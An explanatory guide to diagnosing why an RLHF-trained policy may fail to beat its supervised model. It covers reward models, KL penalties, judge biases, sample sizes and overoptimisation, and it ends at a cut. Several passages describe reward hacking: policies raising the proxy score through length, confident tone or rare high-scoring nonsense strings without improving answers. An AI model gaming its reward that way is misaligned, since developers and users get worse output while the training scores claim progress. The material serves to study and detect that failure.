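# Why a policy trained against a reward model can fail to beat supervised fine-tuning, and how to find the cause

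## The RLHF pipeline and what it should gain over supervised fine-tuning

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its responses. Developers apply it after supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate responses that people wrote, and they expect it to improve on the fine-tuned model. It often does, but after some runs readers like the model's responses no better than before, even though the scores logged during training rose throughout. Several different faults can cause this, and telling them apart requires some knowledge of what each stage of the pipeline optimises.

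### The three stages

A language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Pretraining on a large amount of text produces a model that continues documents rather than answering questions. For example, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) shows the base version of Llama 3.1 405B completing a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. The output begins with George W. Bush, then continues with Florida's governor, online gambling law and the calendar for 2009.

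In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), people write good responses to a set of prompts, and training raises the probability that the model gives to each successive token of those responses. The result is called the supervised model. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) used about 13,000 prompts at this stage for InstructGPT, OpenAI's instruction-following version of GPT-3.

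Next comes the reward model. People look at two or more responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. The reward model starts as a copy of the supervised model, with the final layer swapped for one that outputs a single number, and training adjusts it until the responses people picked tend to get the higher number. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, did this with the following loss, which is still the usual one:

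$$\text{loss}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)\sim D}\big[\ln \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_w) - r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ the response the person preferred, $y_l$ the other response, and $D$ the dataset of such comparisons. The reward model, with parameters $\theta$, gives a response the score $r_\theta(x,y)$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the dataset. The logistic function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns the gap between the two scores into a predicted probability that a person would pick $y_w$. If the gap is zero, that probability is 50% and the loss is 0.69. A gap of 2 in favor of $y_w$ gives 88% and a loss of 0.13, while a gap of 2 in favor of $y_l$ gives 12% and a loss of 2.13.

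The formula uses only the difference between two scores. Adding 10 to every score would change nothing, so a raw score of 3 means very little by itself. Both OpenAI teams therefore shifted their reward models so that the human-written responses had an average score of zero before going further. Ouyang and colleagues also had people rank four to nine responses at once, which yields 6 to 36 pairs per prompt. When they shuffled those pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted in a single pass. They solved this by processing all the pairs from each prompt together.

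The last stage is the reinforcement learning. A copy of the supervised model becomes the policy, the model that training will now change, and a second copy stays frozen as the reference model. The policy generates responses to a stream of prompts, the reward model scores them, and training shifts the policy's probabilities towards responses that score well. The quantity to maximise is

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r_\theta(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\big]$$

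where $\pi$ is the policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the reference model, and $y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)$ means that the policy itself wrote the response. The left-hand term is the average score. The right-hand term is a penalty for moving away from the reference model, and the KL coefficient $\beta$ sets its price. Stiennon and colleagues gave two reasons for having it: it discourages the policy from collapsing onto one kind of response, and it keeps the policy's output close to the sort of text on which the reward model was any good. InstructGPT's objective had a further term that kept training the model on pretraining text, because without it scores on some public language benchmarks dropped. It made little difference to which responses people preferred.

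### KL divergence, with two responses

For a given prompt, the KL divergence of the policy from the reference model is

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\,\ln\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

measured in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. Suppose only two responses are possible, A and B. The reference model gives each of them 50%, and after some training the policy gives A 90% and B 10%. The divergence is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5), or 0.529 − 0.161, which makes 0.37 nats. Had the policy not moved, it would have been zero.

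If A scores 1 and B scores 0, moving from 50% to 90% A raises the average score by 0.4. With β at 0.05, the penalty is about 0.02, so the move is well worth making. With β at 1, the penalty is 0.37, which cancels nearly all of the gain. The best stopping point is then about 73% A, where the score has risen by 0.23 for a penalty of 0.11. β therefore controls how far the policy moves for a given improvement in score.

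Making a response common also takes more KL divergence if the supervised model almost never writes it. If the reference model gave A a probability of only 1%, raising it to 50% would require 1.6 nats, more than four times as much as the move above, for a similar shift in probability.

A real prompt has too many possible responses to sum over, so training code samples a response from the policy and takes the logarithm of the ratio of its two probabilities, which is the sum of the log ratios of its tokens. This value can be negative for a single response, but the average over many of the policy's responses can be negative only because of sampling noise. In some logs, the figure is divided by the number of tokens, which makes it look much smaller. For example, 0.1 nats per token over a 50-token response is 5 nats for the whole response.

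### How scores become updates

RLHF Book's *Lecture 4* shows that the basic update rule fits in a few lines of code. Each response's advantage is its reward minus the average reward of the batch. The update raises the probability of responses with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of those with a negative one.

PPO (proximal policy optimisation), the algorithm behind both OpenAI systems, refines this rule in two ways. First, it calculates an advantage for each token, using an additional network, the value model, to predict at each point in a response how much reward is still to come. The reward model's score arrives only at the last token, while the KL penalty applies at every token. A token's advantage is roughly how much better the outcome was than the value model predicted. Second, PPO limits how much one batch of responses can change the policy. Once a token's probability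 has moved by more than a set fraction, typically 20%, in the direction its advantage favours, that token stops contributing to the update. The policy then generates new responses and the cycle repeats.

RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out) drops the value model, treats the whole response as a single action, and compares each response's reward with the average reward of the other responses to the same prompt. If four responses have rewards of 1, 2, 5 and 8, the worst is compared with the other three's average of 5, so its advantage is 1 − 5 = −4. GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) also samples a group of responses per prompt and needs no value model, but it subtracts the mean of the whole group, usually divides by the group's standard deviation, and keeps PPO's token-by-token limit.

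### What successful runs have gained

Stiennon and colleagues trained models to summarise Reddit posts and asked people to compare the output with summaries written by the original posters. People preferred the summaries from a 1.3B-parameter policy 61% of the time, and those from a supervised model ten times its size 43% of the time. The policies benefited from writing longer summaries. The team estimated that length accounted for about a third of the gap between the supervised model and the policy at 6.7B parameters, which still leaves a substantial gain. The policy also did better when people graded summaries on a seven-point scale. At 6.7B parameters, it received full marks 45% of the time, against 20% for the supervised model.

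The InstructGPT comparison is more direct, since its baseline was the 175B supervised model. InstructGPT had a win rate of 73.4 ± 2% against it, where 50% would have meant no gain, so the supervised response still won on about one prompt in four. (The better-known 85% is the win rate against plain GPT-3, which was not trained on demonstrations.) The supervised baseline was also reasonably strong, since Ouyang and colleagues trained it for 16 epochs and chose among versions of it by their reward-model scores.

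Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024), in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, rebuilt the summarisation pipeline with open code and open models. They used Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, ran everything with four random seeds, and had GPT-3.5 judge the results against the human summaries. The policies' win rate rose with model size. The two larger sizes beat the 1.3B checkpoint that OpenAI had released, and the best 6.9B policy won nearly 80% of its comparisons. Longer summaries were a confounder here too, so the team compared policies and supervised models at matched lengths, and PPO did better at every length. Two of the 1B runs, however, showed signs of overoptimisation. They reached a higher penalised reward than the others but won less than 20% of their comparisons.

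In one of their examples, the writer of the post has been in a relationship for five years and is now falling for a friend. The 1B supervised model's summary mentions the friend but leaves out the girlfriend. The PPO summary includes both, along with the writer's confusion. The 6.9B reward model scored the supervised summary at −3.4, the PPO summary at 2.9 and the human-written one at −1.7.

Hugging Face's *Putting RL back in RLHF* (2024) gives exact figures for smaller models. The company's engineers started from the supervised and reward models of Huang and colleagues, trained with RLOO, and used GPT-4 as the judge. At 1B, the win rate against human summaries rose from 21.3% for the supervised model to 40.1% for the policy. At 6.9B, the policy reached 78.7%. The 1B policy still lost to the human summaries more often than not, so someone who looked only at the 40.1% might have called the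 run a failure, even though it nearly doubled the supervised model's win rate.

None of these experiments gave supervised fine-tuning an equal budget. Stiennon and colleagues said they could not afford to collect a matching quantity of high-quality demonstrations, having already used thousands of hours of labellers' time on comparisons and about 320 GPU-days on reinforcement learning for the 6.7B model. The results show that adding the two later stages can improve a supervised model by a wide margin, but not whether spending the same money on more demonstrations would have done as well.

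In current practice, RLHF comes after supervised fine-tuning and before a newer stage, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which replaces the reward model with an automatic check, such as whether the answer to a sum is correct. Lambert says that supervised fine-tuning teaches format and basic instruction-following, while preference training mostly shapes style and brings a smaller gain in capability. He also says that RLHF generalises far better across domains than supervised fine-tuning. He is summarising the field rather than reporting a measured win rate. If he is right, scores on a test of factual knowledge may change little after a run that readers of the model's output would rate a clear success.

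### Why a gain is possible, and why nobody can count on it

A model trained on human feedback can surpass human demonstrations because judging a response is often easier than writing one. A person who could not write an excellent summary in two minutes can still see that one of two drafts leaves out the main point. Stiennon and colleagues expected the method to be most useful for tasks where good demonstrations take great skill or a lot of time. On Reddit posts, both sizes of their policy beat the human summaries from which the supervised model had learned.

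Imitation also has weaknesses that feedback on whole responses can correct. Supervised training penalises a made-up fact no more than an unusual synonym if the two are equally improbable. It pushes the model towards every demonstration in the dataset, including the poor ones. It also trains only on text that people wrote, so the model gets no practice at recovering from its own mistakes. Reinforcement learning is on-policy, meaning that it trains the model on responses the model itself produces, and it can penalise some of them.

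Much of the gain from RLHF probably comes from making good responses more frequent rather than teaching new skills. When Huang and colleagues compared their fine-tuned models with the pretrained one, most tokens in the summaries were ones the pretrained model would also have ranked first, and the differences clustered at the beginning and the end. A supervised model that writes an excellent summary one time in five has much more to gain from RLHF than one that never does.

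The objective's weak point is that it uses the proxy reward $r_\theta$, the reward model's estimate of what a person would prefer, in place of the gold reward, the quality people actually want. The estimate is rough even for responses like those in the reward model's training data. In a cross-validation test by Ouyang and colleagues, reward models predicted the choices of labellers outside their training group 69.6% of the time. No reward model could have come close to 100%, because the project's training labellers agreed with one another on only 72.6% of comparisons. Reinforcement learning then searches for whatever scores highest under this estimate, including responses unlike any that people compared. A higher proxy reward is therefore evidence, but not proof, of a better model.

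When a policy fails to beat the supervised model, there is usually one of four causes. The reward model may be so weak that its scores barely distinguish the policy's better responses from its worse ones. The KL penalty may be so strong that the policy has hardly changed from its starting point. The run may have been too short, or its updates too small, to achieve the improvement that was possible. Or the policy may be reward hacking, raising its score through features such as length or a confident tone that don't make the response better. In that case, the training curves look the same as in a good run.

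## Checking that the policy really does not beat the supervised model

Sometimes the policy does beat the supervised model, but the evaluation fails to show it. A test on 100 prompts will often miss a modest gain, and a judge biased towards long answers can hide one. Checking for these problems takes far less time than needlessly retraining the reward model.

### The comparison

Both models answer the same prompts. A judge, either a person or another language model, sees each pair of responses without knowing which model wrote which, and picks the better one. Neither model should have seen the prompts at any stage of training. Everything except the weights should match, including the system prompt, the sampling temperature, the length limit and the chat template (the fixed text that surrounds a user's message).

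A mismatch in any of these can create or hide a difference between the models. With the wrong template, a model may keep generating text after its answer should have ended. Reinforcement learning usually makes a policy's output less varied, so at a high temperature the supervised model produces more bad samples than the policy, while at a low temperature it may do as well. The sensible choice is the temperature that users will get. If the policy has learned to write longer answers, a tight length limit will cut off more of its responses mid-sentence, so it helps to record how often each model hits the limit.

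The order of the two responses also affects the verdict. Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, had five recent judge models assess 4,000 pairs of responses from Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote between two anonymous models. Each judge saw every pair in both orders. Swapping the order changed the verdict for 10.6% to 21.5% of pairs, depending on the judge. Han and Kim counted a win only when both orders favoured the same response, and otherwise recorded a tie. Evaluators who judge each pair only once should at least randomise the order.

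Comparing the policy and the supervised model by their win rates against a third model loses information, because when both lose to the third model on a prompt, the result doesn't show which of them did better. Many teams already have such win rates, for example from AlpacaEval, which compares every model's answers to 805 instructions with those of GPT-4 Turbo. *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 models as the fixed opponent on 750 prompts. Even with the best opponent, 39% of the judgements did not separate a typical pair of models. With OpenAI's o3, which beat all the others on about two thirds of the prompts, the figure was 55%. A policy and the supervised model it was trained from are probably more alike than most of those pairs.

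Comparing both models with a much stronger third model also shrinks the effect. Suppose the policy would win 55% of direct comparisons with the supervised model, and the supervised model beats the third model 10% of the time. If strengths combine as they do in chess ratings, the policy will beat the third model about 12% of the time, so its lead falls from 5 points to 2. With 500 prompts and independent results, the margin of error on that difference is 3.9 points. Using the same prompts for both models reduces the margin, since a hard prompt tends to hurt both. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) found that this pairing cut the number of prompts required on one public leaderboard by a median factor of 2.15. The same saving here would reduce the margin to about 2.7 points, which is still larger than the 2-point difference.

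Judges can also be inconsistent across three models, preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that this gets worse as the models get closer in quality, as they are here. Don-Yehiya and colleagues advise comparing models directly whenever there is a natural baseline, which in an RLHF run is always the supervised model.

### How many prompts

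With $n$ prompts and no ties, the 95% margin of error on a win rate near 50% is $1.96\sqrt{0.25/n}$. For 500 prompts, this is 4.4 percentage points, so an observed win rate of 53% is compatible with a true win rate anywhere from 48.6% to 57.4%.

Planning a test takes more prompts than this suggests, because the result should clear the margin even when luck runs slightly against the better model. The usual formula, which Kotawala applies to paired comparisons of language models, is

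$$N = \left(\frac{(1.96 + 0.84)\,\sigma}{\delta}\right)^2$$

Here $\delta$ is how far the true win rate is from 50%, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the result on one prompt, which is about 0.5 if every prompt is a win or a loss. The 1.96 keeps the false alarm rate at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (the test's power). For a true win rate of 55%, $N$ is (2.8 × 0.5 / 0.05)², or about 780.

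| True win rate, leaving out ties | Prompts needed without ties | Prompts needed with 20% ties |
|---|---|---|
| 52% | 4,900 | 6,100 |
| 55% | 780 | 980 |
| 60% | 200 | 250 |
| 65% | 90 | 110 |

By the same formula, a test with 500 prompts will reliably detect a gain of 6.3 points or more. If the true win rate is 55%, the test will fail to reach significance about 40% of the time, making a real and useful gain look like a failure. Don-Yehiya and colleagues give a lower figure of 617 prompts for detecting a 55% win rate because they test in one direction only. The two-sided figure is the right one here because RLHF can also make a model worse.

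Ties are common once each pair has been judged in both orders. In Han and Kim's study they made up 11.6% to 22.1% of the results. Suppose that out of 500 prompts the policy wins 230, loses 170 and ties 100. Counting a tie as half a win gives a win rate of 56%. Leaving the ties out, as *General Synthetic-Powered Inference* (2025) does, gives 230 out of 400, or 57.5%. The significance test is the same in both cases. It divides wins minus losses by the square root of wins plus losses, which gives 60/20 = 3, above the required 1.96. Counting ties as losses is a mistake, because it would give the policy a win rate of 46% even though it clearly beat the supervised model.

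Some teams sample several responses per prompt with different random seeds. This reduces the margin of error, but less than adding prompts does, because results on the same prompt tend to agree. If their correlation is 0.3, four samples on each of 500 prompts give about as much information as 1,050 independent judgements, and the margin of error is 3.0 points. It would be 2.2 points if all 2,000 judgements were independent.

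The margin above covers only the one policy that the team tested, however many prompts there are. A second run with the same settings but a different seed may turn out differently. For example, two of the 1B runs by Huang and colleagues collapsed while the others did not. Suppose four runs score 58%, 55%, 49% and 54%. The average is 54%, but with only four runs its 95% margin is about 6 points, so the settings may not beat the supervised model on average, even though the 58% policy probably does.

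### What model judges get wrong

*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) measured how much judges favour responses that are longer, formatted, shown first or from their own model family. The test used pairs that an unbiased judge should call a tie. For length, one response was a padded version of the other, about 2.8 times as long. For style, the two responses had identical content, but one used markdown (headings, bullet points and bold text) and the other was plain prose. The score is the share of pairs on which the judge picked the longer or more formatted response, minus the share on which it picked the other one.

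| Judge | Bias towards longer | Bias towards markdown |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.72 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.68 |

The bias towards the response shown first was at most 0.04 for any judge. This doesn't contradict Han and Kim, because a judge can change its choice on close pairs when the order is swapped without favouring either position overall. Readability can't explain the markdown result, because on 30 of the pairs two people chose the formatted response 57% of the time on average, while four of the five judges chose it 73% to 97% of the time. Judges did not consistently favour responses from their own model family.

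The samples are small (the length scores come from only 50 pairs), and newer models have since replaced all five judges. The variation between judges is a more durable finding than any one judge's score. A team can build 50 such pairs from its own prompts in an afternoon and test the judge it uses.

For length, there is a standard correction. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, fit a logistic regression to the judge's verdicts:

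$$P(\text{win}) = \text{logistic}\big(\theta + \phi\,\tanh(\Delta/s) + \psi\gamma_x\big)$$

$\Delta$ is how much longer the tested model's response is, and $s$ is the standard deviation of that difference across prompts. The coefficient $\phi$ measures the effect of length, $\psi\gamma_x$ adjusts for the instruction's difficulty, and $\theta$ is the remaining advantage. Setting $\Delta$ to zero and averaging over the prompts gives the length-controlled win rate, an estimate of how often the model would win if both responses were equally long. With only two models, the difficulty term can be dropped because there is no leaderboard from which to estimate it. For example, if $\theta$ is 0.05 and $\phi$ is 0.8, a response one standard deviation longer than the other has a 66% chance of winning. At equal length the chance is 51%, so nearly all of the advantage came from length.

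On AlpacaEval, GPT-4 Turbo's win rate against its own ordinary answers was 22.9% when it was told to be concise and 64.3% when it was told to be detailed. Correcting for length narrowed these to 41.9% and 51.6%. The correction also brought the ranking of models closer to the human votes on Chatbot Arena, raising the correlation from 0.94 to 0.98.

If the policy's answers are longer because they contain more useful information, the length correction will remove part of a real gain, so the results should include both the raw and the corrected figures. The correction also needs prompts on which the policy wrote the shorter response. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) describes a model whose responses were on average 1,883 characters longer than the original model's, and warns that the length-controlled figure may be inaccurate in such cases. It suggests prompting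 the models for shorter or longer answers.

The reward model used in training is the only judge to rule out entirely. Training teaches the policy to raise that model's score, including by exploiting its mistakes, and the two collapsed 1B runs scored higher on it than the other runs. A second reward model trained on the same comparisons is likely to share many of its mistakes. A language model that supplied the preference labels has a milder version of the same problem.

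### When people need to do the judging

Human raters are necessary when nobody has checked the judge on this kind of task, when two judges disagree, or when the policy's answers differ sharply from the supervised model's in length or format. They need to label only a random subset of the answers if the evaluation uses prediction-powered inference, which Arawjo (2026) recommends in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*. This method uses the gap between the human and judge labels on that subset to correct the judge's average over the full set. For example, suppose the policy's win rate is 51% on 1,000 prompts according to the judge. On a random 200 of those prompts, its win rate is 50% according to the judge and 56% according to people. Adding the 6-point gap to 51% gives a corrected win rate of about 57%.

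How much the judge adds to the human labels depends on $\rho^2$, the squared correlation between its scores and theirs:

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N_{\text{lab}}}{1-\rho^2\,(1-N_{\text{lab}}/N)}$$

With 200 human labels, 1,000 prompts and a $\rho^2$ of 0.4, the result is about as precise as 290 human labels alone would give, with a margin of error of nearly 6 points. Arawjo treats 0.4 as the level to aim for and advises using only the human labels if $\rho^2$ is below 0.2. He recommends at least 30 labelled items for each model, with an absolute minimum of 15, but these figures are only what the correction needs to work, and detecting a small gain takes many more.

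A judge's scores need correcting even when the judge agrees closely with people. In an example Arawjo simulated, a new prompt makes a feedback tool's writing shorter and better by 1.5 points on a 25-point scale. The judge favors longer writing by just enough to hide the gain, so its scores show a difference of −0.08. After someone labels 15 items for each version, the corrected estimate is a gain of 1.43, with a 95% interval from 0.53 to 2.32. The judge's agreement with the human labels is 0.83, which most people would consider excellent. A bias toward length could likewise make a policy that had learned to be concise look like a failure.

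Low agreement on single pairs doesn't always ruin the overall result. In Han and Kim's study, the median agreement with the human votes was only 0.22 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Some of the disagreement was noise, because each pair had only one user's vote. Even so, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite identified the better system in 22 of the 23 matchups where the human votes were decisive. GPT-6 Luna reached a significant conclusion in 14 of the 23 and was right in 7 of those 14. This problem could not have been detected from Luna's verdicts alone, and collecting more of them would not have fixed it.

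### How a real gain can stay hidden

The test prompts may differ from the training prompts, which can hide a gain. If the policy trained on requests for advice, but only a quarter of the test prompts are such requests, a 65% win rate on those and 50% on the rest average to 53.75%, which is within the margin of error around 50% for 500 prompts. The team can hold back some prompts from the same source as the training prompts and report the win rate on them separately. If the policy improves only on those prompts, the gain still counts, though it is probably narrower than the team wanted.

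Gains in one category can also cancel losses in another. A policy that wins 60% of 250 writing prompts and 40% of 250 coding prompts scores 50% overall, even though both results differ from 50% by more than the 6.2-point margin for a category of that size. It is best to choose a few categories before looking at the results, because with ten categories and no real differences, there is a 40% chance that at least one will appear significant.

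A judge that makes random errors pulls every win rate towards 50%. If it has probability $a$ of picking the response that readers would prefer, a true win rate $w$ shows up as $0.5 + (2a-1)(w-0.5)$. With $a$ at 0.7, a true 60% looks like 54%, and detecting it takes about 1,200 prompts instead of 200. You can check for this by giving the judge some pairs where the better response is known. Soumik cut off complete responses partway through, and his judges preferred the complete version 88% to 100% of the time. A judge that does badly on such an easy test is no use for comparing two similar models.

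Finally, the supervised model may be unusually good. Hugging Face's 1B supervised model started far behind the human summaries, which left reinforcement learning plenty to improve. A model fine-tuned on carefully filtered answers from a much stronger model may leave far less room for improvement, and detecting a true gain of 2 points takes thousands of prompts. Comparing the supervised model with a third model helps show how strong it is. If it already wins about half its comparisons with the demonstrations it learned from, a small gain from RLHF is unsurprising. Best-of-n sampling measures the remaining room for improvement more directly.

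Sometimes a team starts a run from an early supervised checkpoint, then compares the policy with a better supervised model trained in the meantime. If the policy beats the checkpoint it started from but loses to the newer model, the reinforcement learning worked, and the next run should start from the newer model.

### Checklist and verdict

- Compare the policy directly with the exact checkpoint it started from.
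- Use at least 800 held-out prompts, or about 1,000 if a fifth of the results are likely to be ties, and fix the number in advance.
- Match the template, system prompt, temperature and length limit, and record how often each model hits the limit.
- Judge every pair in both orders and count disagreements as ties.
- Keep the training reward model out of the judging.
- Test the judge on pairs with a known answer, and have people label a random subset.
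- Report the raw and length-controlled win rates, and the results for a few categories chosen beforehand.

If the whole 95% interval is above 50%, the policy is better, though the gain may be too small to matter. If the whole interval is below 50%, the policy is worse.

If the interval includes 50%, there is no detectable difference, but the models may still differ. A win rate of 51% on 500 prompts has an interval of 46.6% to 55.4%, so a worthwhile gain is still possible and the next step is to add prompts. The same win rate on 2,000 prompts has an interval of 48.8% to 53.2%, which rules out a 5-point gain, so the search for a cause in the training run can begin.

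## How the possible gain depends on how far the policy moves

When an evaluation has ruled out a worthwhile gain, it helps to know how large a gain was possible. A policy 0.02 nats from the supervised model writes almost the same responses as that model, so even a perfect reward model could not have made it much better. A policy 50 nats away could have become much better or much worse.

With a few assumptions, we can use the KL divergence and the reward model's accuracy to calculate the possible gain. The result is optimistic because the calculation ignores overoptimisation. Only experiments can show where the real gain starts to fall as the KL divergence increases.

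### The best policy for a given KL coefficient

The penalised objective has an exact solution. For each prompt, the best policy takes the reference model's probability for every response, multiplies it by exp(reward/β), and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

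To check this, solve the formula for the reward, which gives $r = \beta\ln(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}}) + \beta\ln Z$, and put that into the objective. For one prompt, the objective becomes

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \beta\ln Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

Only the last term depends on the policy. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same, so the maximum is at $\pi = \pi^*$.

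In the earlier two-response example, the scores of 1 and 0 become weights of e (about 2.72) and 1 when β is 1, which gives the 73%. When β is 0.05, the better response has a weight of e²⁰, or nearly 500 million, and the worse one has a probability of almost zero. A response that the reference model never writes still has a probability of zero, however high its score.

Some teams cap the KL divergence at a budget $K$ instead of penalizing it. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, shows that the solution has the same form as with a penalty, with β set so that the divergence equals $K$. In theory, choosing a budget is therefore equivalent to choosing β.

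### How much reward each nat buys

Suppose that the reward model's scores for the reference model's responses to a prompt follow a Gaussian distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Multiplying a Gaussian density by exp(r/β) and completing the square gives

$$e^{-(r-\mu)^2/2\sigma^2}\,e^{r/\beta} \;\propto\; e^{-(r-\mu-\sigma^2/\beta)^2/2\sigma^2}$$

This is another Gaussian with the same spread, and its mean is higher by σ²/β. That is the gain in proxy reward. The KL divergence between two Gaussians with the same σ is the squared distance between their means divided by 2σ², which here makes σ²/(2β²). (It equals the divergence between the two models' responses, because the reweighting treats all responses with the same score alike.) Eliminating β leaves

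$$\text{proxy gain} = \sigma\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$$

With σ at 1, a β of 1 gives a gain of 1 at a KL divergence of 0.5 nats, a β of 0.5 gives a gain of 2 at 2 nats, and a β of 0.25 gives a gain of 4 at 8 nats. Doubling the gain always quadruples the KL divergence. At each of these optima, moving slightly further would raise the score by β per nat, which is exactly the amount the penalty would subtract.

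The σ in this formula is the spread of scores among responses to the same prompt. It excludes differences between prompts because the policy can't choose its prompts. If the reward model gives nearly the same score to every response the policy might write to a prompt, σ is small and so is the possible gain, even if the policy moves far.

Mroueh proves that no training algorithm can gain more than σ√(2·KL) if the rewards are sub-Gaussian, a fairly general condition meaning that extreme scores are no more common than under a Gaussian with parameter σ. *Post-Training at the Edge of Detectability* (2026) derives the same limit and finds that the penalised objective is highest at a KL of σ²/(2β²) nats, as in the Gaussian case. A policy that has moved 8 nats could therefore have gained up to 4σ in proxy reward. If it has gained only 1σ, most of the movement went into changes that did not raise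 the proxy reward.

The Gaussian formula gives unrealistic results at small values of β. With σ at 1 and β at 0.05, the optimum is 200 nats from the reference policy and 20 standard deviations above the mean, a level that about one response in 10⁸⁸ would reach under a Gaussian. The team usually stops a run with such settings long before the penalty balances the reward.

### From proxy reward to win rate

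Now let the reward model be imperfect. Suppose that proxy and gold rewards are jointly Gaussian under the reference model, with correlation ρ. For two responses to the same prompt, the chance that the reward model ranks them in the same order as the gold reward is

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin\rho}{\pi}$$

An accuracy of 60% therefore means a correlation of only 0.31. At 50% the correlation is zero, and at 100% it is 1.

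Raising the proxy reward by √(2·KL) standard deviations raises the gold reward by ρ times as many of its own standard deviations. To find the win rate, take one response from the policy and one from the reference model. The difference between their gold rewards has a mean of ρ√(2·KL) and a standard deviation of √2, so the policy's response is the better one with probability

$$\text{win rate} = \Phi\big(\rho\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}\big)$$

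where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard Gaussian. The table shows the results of this formula. They are a model calculation, and nobody has measured them on a real policy.

| KL divergence from the reference model | 60% accuracy (ρ = 0.31) | 70% accuracy (ρ = 0.59) | 80% accuracy (ρ = 0.81) | 100% accuracy (ρ = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 nats | 52% | 53% | 55% | 56% |
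| 0.5 nats | 59% | 66% | 72% | 76% |
| 2 nats | 67% | 80% | 87% | 92% |

At a distance of 0.02 nats, even a flawless reward model would raise the win rate to only 56%, and detecting that reliably takes about 620 prompts. If the reward model were 60% accurate, the test would need around 5,000 prompts or more. A team that finds no gain at this distance has therefore learned very little about its reward model.

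The formula can also be solved for the KL divergence needed to reach a win rate $w$, which is $(\Phi^{-1}(w)/\rho)^2$. A 60% win rate takes about 0.1 nats if the reward model is 80% accurate and 0.67 nats if it is 60% accurate. In this calculation, a weak reward model doesn't rule out a gain, but the policy has to move further to achieve it.

Accuracy here means agreement with the gold reward on pairs of responses from the reference model. A reward model's score on a public test set can be quite different, because responses in a test pair may differ more obviously and human labels contain errors.

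### Why the calculation never turns down

At 10 nats, the formula gives a win rate of 84% for a reward model with 60% accuracy, and the win rate keeps rising as the policy moves further. Nobody should expect this from a real run, because the calculation keeps ρ constant however far the policy moves, even though the reward model was trained on few responses like the ones the policy eventually writes.

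*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives a short proof of the same point. If the proxy reward is the gold reward plus independent Gaussian noise, and the gold reward is also Gaussian, then the expected gold reward rises linearly with the proxy score. The slope is the gold reward's variance divided by the sum of the gold reward's variance and the noise variance. The noise makes the gain smaller than the proxy reward suggests, but a higher proxy score still means a higher gold reward on average. If the gold reward falls as the proxy score rises, something other than this kind of noise must be responsible.

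The possible gain also depends on the distribution of the reward model's errors. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that if the errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, and quality has no upper limit, the gold reward of the optimal policy grows without limit as β approaches zero. With heavy-tailed errors, where huge errors are not very rare, a policy can reach any proxy reward at almost no KL divergence and be no better than the policy it started from.

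For example, suppose the reference model writes a nonsense string once in 10,000 responses and the reward model scores it 1,000. Raising its frequency to 1% adds less than 0.04 nats of KL divergence and raises the average score by 9.9. The policy is slightly worse, because 1% of its responses are now nonsense and the rest have hardly changed, yet both the reward and the KL divergence look good in the logs.

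Reward models don't seem to be quite that bad. When Kwa and colleagues scored 16,000 responses from Llama 7B-chat with the Starling 7B-alpha reward model, the scores were roughly Gaussian. They also searched for high-scoring strings with a method designed for adversarial attacks. Llama was so unlikely to produce the best one that writing it 1% of the time would move the policy 13.35 nats from Llama, and this would raise the average reward by less than 0.03. But Kwa and colleagues think the independence assumption fails in practice, and their guarantee that gold reward keeps rising depends on it.

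### Measured curves rise and then fall

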